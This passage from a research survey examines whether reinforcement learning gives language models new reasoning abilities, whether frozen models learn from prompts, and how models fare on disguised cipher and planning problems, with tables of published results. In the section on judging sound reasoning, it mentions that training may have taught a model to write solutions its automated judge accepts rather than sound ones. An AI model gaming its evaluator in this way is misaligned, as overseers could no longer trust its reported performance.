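| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
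|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of the trained Qwen models on MATH-500 and beat them on HumanEval, a programming test unlike the mathematics problems they had trained on. It also kept the base model's coverage at large $k$. But lowering the temperature alone produced about two thirds of GRPO's gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Power sampling's large advantage over GRPO with Phi is weak evidence for the method, because GRPO had made that model worse.

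Later work reduced the compute the method needs. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly where the model is uncertain. It reports 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and speedups of up to 12.6 times. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) eliminates the repeated rewriting.

The method has done much less well on harder problems and newer models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models and a Llama model with reinforcement learning and measured how much of the improvement power sampling could reproduce. It reproduced between 18% and 27% on MATH-500. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, and Qwen3-4B failed to reach a final answer nearly twice as often as with ordinary sampling. Their baseline was sampling at a fairly low temperature, a stricter standard than the ordinary sampling Karan and Du used. That explains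 only part of the difference, because Karan and Du's method still recovers more than 60% of the gain on MATH-500 for both of their Qwen models when compared with their own low-temperature scores.

### A few decisive words

Zhang and colleagues also identified where in the text the improvement occurred. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems and compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. If the tokens matched, the base model continued as usual. Otherwise, they used the trained model's token.

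The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the 19.3% the trained model scored alone. One would expect this if the base model already had most of the skills involved but was poor at choosing when to use them. In one solution, the trained model inserted "Wait" after a sum, and the base model then checked for double counting.

Simple habits explain only part of this. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at certain points lowered it to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words that depended on the problem.

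The mixture's results also bear on the coverage argument. At 256 samples, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61.5% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be chance. If both leads are real, the trained model's choices helped the mixture solve problems that the base model alone rarely solved, although this benefit did not appear in the trained model's own coverage curve.

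### Counting only sound reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage on AIME when $k$ is large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. One AIME problem asks about the diagonals of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480.

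By the usual measure, which checks only the final answer, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, which is easier, and training made no improvement on Minerva.

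A smaller reasoning model judged each solution three times, because there were too many for people to read. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and report the gap under strict and lenient ways of combining the three verdicts. They acknowledge that the gap may instead exist because training taught the model to write solutions in which this judge finds no mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked solutions by hand, though on far fewer problems and with a smaller model. Among the AIME problems that their base model rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases. So the base models can sometimes reason correctly about hard problems, but Wen and colleagues' result suggests that they do so less often than ordinary coverage implies.

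Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. If a fifth of the samples reason soundly, the average reward is 0.26. Sound reasoning earns more than this on average and faulty reasoning earns less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This effect weakens once nearly every answer is correct. On training problems the model almost always answered correctly, the judge typically still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers.

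Programming problems give better evidence, since guessing rarely passes a full set of tests. AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1 each applied reinforcement learning to a distilled 7-billion-weight model, and the trained models kept a lead in coverage over the starting model on LiveCodeBench at up to 1,024 samples. Skywork-OR1's lead came from medium and hard problems. The mathematics version of Skywork-OR1 showed no such lead, even when only answers with sound reasoning counted. The programming models that Yue and colleagues tested showed no lead either, so the outcome depends on the training recipe as well as the subject.

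### Longer training and problems with no recorded success

Another reply is that most experiments stop training too early. NVIDIA's ProRL project ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, using many kinds of tasks and safeguards against losing variety. Four ProRL researchers later joined Wu and colleagues in testing the result on about 3,400 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question.

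The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone produces some changes in both directions. If the success rate on a question is exactly one in the number of samples, each model solves it 63% of the time, so a comparison of two identical models would show a loss on 23% of such questions and a gain on another 23%. Because chance produces losses and gains equally often, it can't explain why losses were more than three times as common.

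The results varied a lot between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one sample and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 samples, as Claim A predicts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one sample and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 samples the starting model led by 40% to 30%. On three tasks, however, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of samples shown. One of them, arc_1d, is a one-dimensional relative of the ARC puzzles.

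The 48 new solutions are the strongest evidence here that training created a new ability, but after 1,024 failures the base model's true success rate could still be about 0.3%. If the rate were 0.1% on each of 10,000 similar training problems, eight samples per problem would produce about 80 correct solutions, enough for reinforcement learning to begin working. Training can build on successes that are too rare for the evaluation to detect.

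### Combining known skills

Experiments on composition test whether a model that has mastered two operations separately can learn to chain them. They matter for Chollet's theory that new programs are combinations of old parts.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Each solution forms a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve games with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes that had not occurred there, so it had learned more than a list of complete solutions. It did better with balanced trees than with deep, lopsided ones.

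*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

In a controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to evaluate and invert expressions in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five such problems. The models improved substantially on these longer chains if their earlier training had included some chains of two. If it had included only single problems, they did not improve, although they had every skill they needed.

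Another 2025 experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found the opposite. Reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills that it had only used separately. *Select and Improve* notes the conflict without resolving it. One possible explanation is that the models differed in how often they produced a correct chain by chance, since GRPO has nothing to reinforce until a model produces one.

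### Where the debate stands

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mainly improves the selection of correct answers on problems that the base model already solves sometimes, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence. Most of the evidence by 2026 fitted this compromise, including the results on composition and on harder programming problems, and Wu and colleagues' counts, which showed a small number of new successes.

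The survey's compromise is based mostly on experiments with models of at most 32 billion weights, because larger experiments are expensive. Companies rarely release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on those systems. A modest training run on a 7-billion-weight model doesn't establish the limits of what a leading company's training can add.

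### Does a rare success mean that the ability was already there?

Whether a solution is "present" in a base model is a matter of degree, so any cut-off needs a justification. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues would say that a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 samples could already solve it, even if its trained version solves it nearly every time. But they also concede that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries.

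One justification is that 1,000 tries is few compared with the $10^{18}$ that blind search needed in the earlier example of a 30-line program. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has supplied 50 of the 60 bits needed to find the program, leaving 10 for further training. In that sense, the defenders of Claim A are right that the model had most of the needed information before reinforcement learning began.

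Ten bits can still determine whether a system is useful. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough with a proof checker, but a user who has no way to check the answers can't pick out the right one. *Beyond Pass@k*, a 2025 paper on reasoning boundaries (not the study of coding agents with the same title), proposes counting a problem only if at least a chosen share of samples are correct. In the example with three problems, the trained model leads by two problems to one at a threshold of 20%, while the base model leads by three to two at 0.5%. Both thresholds are reasonable, but only the 20% threshold measures whether a person could rely on the model.

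Greater reliability also becomes harder to distinguish from a new ability as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time and the trained model 90%. The base model completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts, so 1,000 samples will almost certainly all fail, while the trained model succeeds 59% of the time. The same training would seem only to have made sampling more efficient if researchers tested single steps, but to have created a new ability if they tested the whole task.

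Rare successes also do not settle Chollet's question, because the base model's one correct solution in 1,000 could be a stored template or a new combination of parts. Proof that reinforcement learning creates new abilities would not refute Claim B either, because this training changes the weights.

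## Controlled tests of learning from the prompt

To test Claim B, that a frozen model cannot learn while in use, researchers need to know what the model had learned before it received the prompt. They can train a small transformer from scratch on generated data, so that they know everything it was trained on. They can also give large language models randomly generated tasks that are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

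### Fitting functions absent from training

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on numbers alone, with no text. For each prompt they drew 20 random coefficients $w_1,\dots,w_{20}$, which define a linear function:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{20}x_{20}$$

Each prompt listed random inputs with a function's outputs for them, and the network had to predict the output for one more input. The function's coefficients changed with every prompt, so the network had to get them from the context. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on new functions.

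On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, just enough to determine 20 coefficients, and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the best possible method for this problem, has an error of exactly 0 with 20 or more examples.

Memorisation cannot explain this result. The network was trained on 32 million functions, but even if it had stored them all and chosen the best match for each test, its error would have been about 0.2. Another run used only 10,000 different training functions. The best match would then have had an error of about 0.5, yet the network did nearly as well as before. Chollet held that a fitted curve generalises only to new points close to many old ones, but these test functions were not close to the training functions in that sense.

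In one test with unusual prompts, each input coordinate kept the same sign in all the examples, while the new input usually had a different pattern of signs. The error after 40 examples was still only 0.004, which rules out copying from the nearest example. But when the inputs were three times as large as in training, the error rose to 0.58. The network had learned a method that works for new functions but not for inputs of every size.

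The same method also worked for other kinds of function. After 100 examples from a random decision tree, a transformer trained on trees of exactly this type had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a popular program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use. The comparison favours the transformer because of its earlier training.

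These results clearly show adaptation but are weaker evidence of rule acquisition. The coefficients are new, but every training prompt had the form "multiply and add", so Chollet could say that the network retrieves a stored program and puts in new values. That program, however, is a method for working out the values from examples, which is a learning procedure.

### Gradient descent inside a frozen network

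von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, identified one such procedure. They used linear attention, a simplified form in which the layer multiplies the query by each stored key, multiplies the result by the matching value, and adds everything up. Ordinary attention also rescales the scores so that they sum to one.

Take the earlier example again, in which the hidden rule is $y=wx$, the context contains 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the new input is 4. Gradient descent starts from $w=0$ and reduces the squared error:

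$$L(w)=\tfrac12\left[(w-3)^2+(2w-6)^2\right]$$

At $w=0$ the slope is $-(1\times3+2\times6)=-15$. A step of size 0.1 therefore moves $w$ to 1.5, and the prediction for 4 becomes 6.

An attention layer can produce the same prediction without ever calculating $w$. Let the frozen matrices make each example's key equal to its input and its value equal to 0.1 times its output, and let the query be the new input. The layer then returns

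$$(4\times1)(0.1\times3)+(4\times2)(0.1\times6)=1.2+4.8=6$$

Both calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. A second layer can take another step if the first also subtracts the current predictions from the example outputs, which leaves $3-1.5=1.5$ and $6-3=3$. Repeating the calculation with these remainders raises the prediction from 6 to 9. A third layer brings it to 10.5, closer to the correct answer of 12.

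This construction shows only what a network could do, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems. Its weights almost matched the construction, apart from a difference in scale. Gradient descent with a step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. For instance, a step of 0.1 on the examples 3 → 9 and 6 → 18 moves $w$ from 0 to 13.5, when the correct value is 3. The trained layer's error grew in the same way on inputs outside its training range. These shared errors are good evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent, because many different methods would give the same correct answers.

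Large language models are very different from this layer. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes such analyses for relying on linear attention, regression tasks and tokens that contain both an input and its output. Von Oswald and colleagues partly addressed the last point with a two-layer network that received inputs and outputs as separate tokens. The network appeared to learn to join them in its first layer and then take one step of gradient descent in its second. But the match with gradient descent was looser with ordinary attention, and the researchers expected their account to explain only part of in-context learning. The experiment establishes that ordinary training can put a learning algorithm into frozen weights, but it does not establish that chatbots use this particular algorithm.

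### How varied the training has to be

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, turned the dispute between retrieval and learning into a measurement. They trained transformers on a limited number of linear functions and compared their predictions with those of two methods. The first only recalls. It gives each function from training a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples, and averages their predictions. For a known coefficient $w^{(i)}$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the weight is proportional to

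$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)}x_j\right)^2\right)$$

The second method is ridge regression, which works out new coefficients from the examples, with a slight pull towards zero.

Suppose the training data contained only "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt gives 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. The total squared error is 5 for the first rule and 20 for the second, so their weights are in the ratio $e^{-10}$ to $e^{-40}$. The recall method therefore puts almost all the weight on "multiply by 2" and predicts 8 for an input of 4. More examples of tripling would shift the weight even further toward this wrong rule. Ridge regression estimates $w=15/(5+0.25)=2.86$ and predicts 11.4, and more examples would bring its prediction closer to 12.

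The functions in the experiment had eight coefficients. Transformers trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the recall method and did badly on new functions. With more training functions, they increasingly outperformed the recall method. When the number of functions was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, further training on the same functions made the network more like the recall method. Above that threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression and nearly optimal on new functions.

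This is surprising because the recall method is the best possible strategy for the training data. Above the threshold, the networks did slightly worse than the recall method on their training functions and much better on new ones. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the networks could still be recalling functions they had stored imprecisely. They added imprecision to the recall method, using whatever amount worked best, and the transformer still beat it.

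The threshold rose only about fourfold, to roughly 65,000 functions, when the number of coefficients went from 8 to 32. The number of stored functions needed to cover all the possible ones would grow exponentially. Making a small network larger also raised the threshold, presumably because a network that can memorise more functions must be trained on more of them before it stops memorising.

So transformers with the same architecture can fit either Chollet's description or Greenblatt's, depending on how varied their training was. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text, so there is no direct way to tell which side of the threshold a language model is on. The mix of tasks may matter as well as their number. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training on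 distributions where extreme cases are relatively common helps a model select the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise worse, especially from few examples.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a network's choice between strategies as the best adaptation to the training data that its computational limits allow. This approach predicted much of the networks' behavior throughout training without using their weights.

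### Context as a temporary change of weights

The theorem by Dherin and colleagues, that one can replace a context by a correction to the weights, also comes with a formula for the correction. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and $a+\delta$ its output with the context. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. Removing the context therefore requires a correction $\Delta W$ such that $(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$. The smallest one is

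$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the correction by $a$ gives $W\delta$, as required, because $a^{\top}a=\lVert a\rVert^2$. The correction has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. It changes the output of $W$ only for inputs that have a component along $a$.

The formula holds for useless contexts too, so Dherin and colleagues compared the correction with real training. They gave a transformer a series of regression examples in its context and calculated the implied corrections. Separately, they fine-tuned the same network on the same examples. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. In this setting, then, putting examples in the context had much the same effect as training on them.

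The correction still differs from a lasting change of weights because it disappears along with the context and depends on the token the network is processing, so every new token needs another one. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the many corrections with a single fixed one that also worked for new inputs, but only in a one-layer network. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to more realistic transformer blocks, again with tests only on simple regression. These results are evidence of adaptation, which seems to differ from weight change more in how long it lasts than in kind.

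### Recognising a task or learning it

The rival account is that examples in a prompt only select among tasks the model can already do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls in-context learning an exciting new type of learning, and then explains it as activating the right knowledge in the model's weights.

Raventós and colleagues attribute the mathematical version to Xie and colleagues, who proposed that a model learns a range of tasks in training and uses the examples to locate the relevant one. For examples $E$ and a question $q$, this amounts to

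$$P(\text{answer}\mid E,q)=\sum_{\text{tasks }t}P(\text{answer}\mid t,q)\,P(t\mid E,q)$$

Training alone determines the first factor, and the examples affect only the second. The recall method in the regression experiment is a case of this formula. Raventós and colleagues therefore confirmed the account for networks with little variety in their training. They refuted it for networks with a lot of variety, at least if the known tasks are the training functions.

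Some uses of language models must work by recognition. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives the example of a prompt with a few English sentences and their Spanish translations. The model then translates other sentences into Spanish, though no one could learn Spanish from so few examples.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that recognition explains more than one might expect. The researchers gave language models examples with random labels, as if someone had marked film reviews "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin. Performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format.

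This is strong evidence that the models were not learning those tasks from the labels. But a model that can already judge film reviews has little to learn from more of them. The design shows that models can perform familiar tasks without correct labels, but it does not test whether they can use correct labels on unfamiliar tasks.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition, which is identifying a task and applying what the model already knows about it, from task learning, which is picking up a link between inputs and labels that was not in the training data. If the labels for film reviews were "7" and "3", for example, a model could learn which meant "positive" only from the labelled examples in the prompt.

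Across GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but did not improve with larger models. It also did not improve with more examples, which makes sense because they add little once a model has identified a familiar task. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse in models where they competed more.

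So large frozen models do adapt to new information in the prompt, which contradicts Claim B if learning means adaptation. But linking "positive" to "7" is a very small new rule, and Chollet's theory can easily accommodate it.

### Randomly generated languages

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, gave language models a harder test. They generated simple artificial languages with the letters a, b and c. A machine with three states defines each language. Each letter moves the machine from one state to another, and each state either accepts or rejects the string so far.

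In one of these languages, the letter a counts as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and the machine outputs 1 whenever the running total is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. For the string bbbb, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The second and third letters are both b and both follow an output of 0, but they produce different outputs. To predict the outputs, a solver has to keep track of the hidden total.

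The study used two tasks. In the prediction task, the prompt shows 30 letters with the first 29 outputs, and the model must give the last output. In the completion task, the prompt shows 30 accepted strings and the beginning of another, which the model must finish so that the machine accepts it. For comparison, an n-gram program looks for earlier places where the last few symbols occurred and copies what usually came next. A brute-force program checks every possible three-state machine against the examples.

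| Method | Prediction | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 96.4% | 100% |
| 4-gram program | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, told how the languages work | 96.7% | 87.5% |

Without a description of the languages, all the language models did worse than the 4-gram program on both tasks. They did use the prompt, since always giving the more common output would have scored only 69% on prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better at prediction when the prompt described the machine as a house whose rooms stand for the states. With that description, its written reasoning about the divisible-by-3 language was shallow. The model usually found that *a* leaves the output unchanged, and often that *b* or *c* after a 1 gives a 0, but in 1,000 attempts it never used the words "sum" or "modulo".

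GPT-5's results with a description are more favourable to language models. When told that a three-state machine produced the outputs, GPT-5 matched the brute-force program on prediction. There are 78,786 such machines, so identifying one takes about 16 bits of information. The description is the same for every language, so GPT-5 must have got nearly all of that information from the examples. A frozen model therefore adapted to a random rule, possibly with some trial and error in its hidden reasoning.

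Chollet could reply that the description supplied the template and GPT-5 only filled in the values. On his theory, the result without the description matters more, because the model had to work out what kind of rule it was facing. In that test it did worse than a program that counts short sequences, though the programs had an advantage because their designers knew the task. Gupta and colleagues concede that there are too few three-state machines to guarantee that most are absent from the training data.

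The transformer design does not prevent this kind of learning. Gupta and colleagues cite *In-Context Language Learning*, which found that transformers trained on such languages learn new ones from context better than n-gram programs do, even when the languages have 4 to 12 states. This agrees with the regression experiments, in which training determined whether a network could learn from its context. GPT-5 was the newest model in the comparison, and OpenAI has released several generations since, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

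### Rules and grammars given in the prompt

A model can also acquire a rule by being told it. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models a randomly generated grammar and asked whether the grammar could produce a given string. For example, a tiny grammar might say that a sentence is A followed by B, where A is "t43 t51" and B is "t66 t72". This grammar produces "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The grammars in the study had up to 500 rules for combining parts, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

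Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, correctly derived a five-symbol string by applying one rule three times in a row. A particular random grammar is almost certainly absent from the training data, so this meets the definition of rule acquisition. It is an undemanding form, though, because the model did not have to discover the rules, and checking a string against a grammar is a standard procedure it could have learned in training.

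On the largest grammars, every model fell to about chance. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, at 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Longer strings take much more computation, but the models' reasoning got longer only up to a point, then got shorter well before reaching the length limit. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they found that the models had switched from working through the rules to guessing. Low scores on hard cases therefore do not show how well the models would do if they kept applying the right method. The tests date from April and May 2025, before GPT-5 was released.

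Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Gemma models on the task, but accuracy did not improve significantly, so frozen weights were not the main problem, at least for those models.

*RELIC* is a formal counterpart of the experiment Patel cited against Chollet, in which a model translates a rare language using a grammar book in its prompt. Tanzer and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Petty and colleagues note that the translations are hard to check and that the test does not show how the complexity of the description affects performance.

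A grammar book contains explanations of the grammar and example sentences with translations. In 2024 Aycock and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The model still adapted, since it used Kalamang words it could hardly have known before. But Patel's example is impressive mainly if the model learned the grammar by reading about it, and the translation scores give little evidence of that. The model could have matched words and phrases to the translated examples, helped by its general knowledge of languages, which is compatible with Chollet's account.

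## Tests on disguised and altered problems

Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's training data contained a given problem, but they can change the problem. Researchers keep its logic but alter its wording, its numbers or one condition, then see whether accuracy falls. A fall suggests that the model was retrieving a solution to the familiar version, while steady accuracy suggests that it was using a general procedure. Neither result is conclusive, because a change can make a problem harder for any solver, and a model may still retrieve the solution to a familiar problem despite the changes.

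### The Caesar cipher

In the interview with Patel, Chollet gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW, and a shift of 9 turns it into LJC, since the count from T continues past Z to A, B and C. Chollet said that language models could handle shifts of 3 or 5, which are common in online examples, but would fail at 9. He concluded that they had memorised specific cases, since a solver with the general algorithm should handle any shift equally well.

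Early measurements mostly supported him. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports tests of shift ciphers at every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of messages at a shift of 13, which people in online forums use to hide spoilers, and none at any other shift. GPT-4 had noticeable success only at 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in a large collection of web text.

However, the size of the shift can affect accuracy even when a solver uses a general method. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. It averaged 32% accuracy over all shifts, compared with zero at most shifts when it answered directly. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again between 20 and 25, where counting the other way is quicker because moving back 25 places is the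 same as moving forward one. A solver that counts along the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes would produce this pattern, so a drop in accuracy between shifts of 3 and 9 isn't a clear sign of memorisation.

The jump in accuracy at a shift of 13 is much better evidence of memorization, because that shift takes the most counting. GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a common word than when it was a nonsense string. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was partly remembering and partly reasoning with errors.

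Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested Chollet's shift of 9 directly. They gave GPT-4o 25 texts for each combination of task and shift:

| Task | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

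GPT-4o could decode most English texts with a shift of 9 but could not encode them, although encoding is just the reverse process. It wrote out the letter substitutions before answering only when decoding, which probably explains part of the gap. When asked for a Python function as well as an answer, it wrote a function that was correct for every shift, but its answer was often wrong. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the code. Even so, the code works for any shift, so the model had stored the general algorithm and not just special cases, as Chollet had said.

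Adding 50 worked examples to the prompt barely helped. The prompt already stated the shift, so the examples contained no new rule for GPT-4o to learn, and its difficulty was in applying the rule it had. The result therefore does not support Claim B, that a frozen model cannot learn in use.

Reasoning models have largely overcome that difficulty. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on decoding shift ciphers. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the answers were likely, it did about equally well with the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12, but when they were less likely, it did better with 13.

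Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, gave models 25 likely words at each of the 25 shifts. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of them. o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, decoded 98.4% at its highest effort setting, missing ten of the 625 words. Even if all ten errors had occurred at a shift of 9, o3-mini would have decoded 15 of the 25 words there. So Chollet's example does not hold for reasoning models, at least with common words. The test did not include rare words, which gave o1-preview the most trouble.

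### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and only from the top of a stack. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from researchers at Arizona State University, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions, objects and relations with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so the two versions are identical to it.

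Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared the versions on 600 problems with three to five blocks. These are the scores without a worked example, using misleading words as the disguise:

| Model | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

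No model before o1-preview reached 5% on the disguised problems, even with a worked example. o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3%, when random strings replaced the misleading words. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar fall on a delivery-planning problem, from 94% to 52%.

Even without disguise, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and produced a full but useless plan in 54%.

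In June 2024, a writer on AI safety who uses the name eggsyntax objected in a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that the disguise was unfair. In the disguised problems, one object can "feast" another, and "pain object" is a fact. Such phrases conflict with ordinary English, which is what language models know best. The versions with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person too. eggsyntax called for a disguise consistent with ordinary English.

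One result counts against this objection. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised terms back into Blocksworld, it still solved only 10%, far below its 35% on the plain version. If strange vocabulary had been the whole problem, the key should have helped more. But the objection is right that the fall in scores doesn't prove the model was fetching stored plans. Anyone who plans by picturing the blocks will also do worse when the words no longer suggest blocks. Scores from people on the same disguised problems would help to tell the two explanations apart.

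Newer models' performance drops much less when problems are disguised. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They disguised the problems with random strings and gave the models no tools.

| Solver | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
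| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved 21 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in plain form and 12 in disguised form, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 and 31. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised disguised problems from their structure. It did so for four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld. On the four kinds it never recognised, it solved 141 plain problems and 134 disguised ones, a loss of seven. It also lost seven on the kinds it recognised, so recognition does not explain why its score held up.

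A random string has no meaning outside the prompt that defines it, so a frozen model that plans with such strings for dozens of steps has to use what it has just read. These results are therefore further evidence of adaptation, but they are weaker evidence against Chollet, because the planning method could still come from training. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

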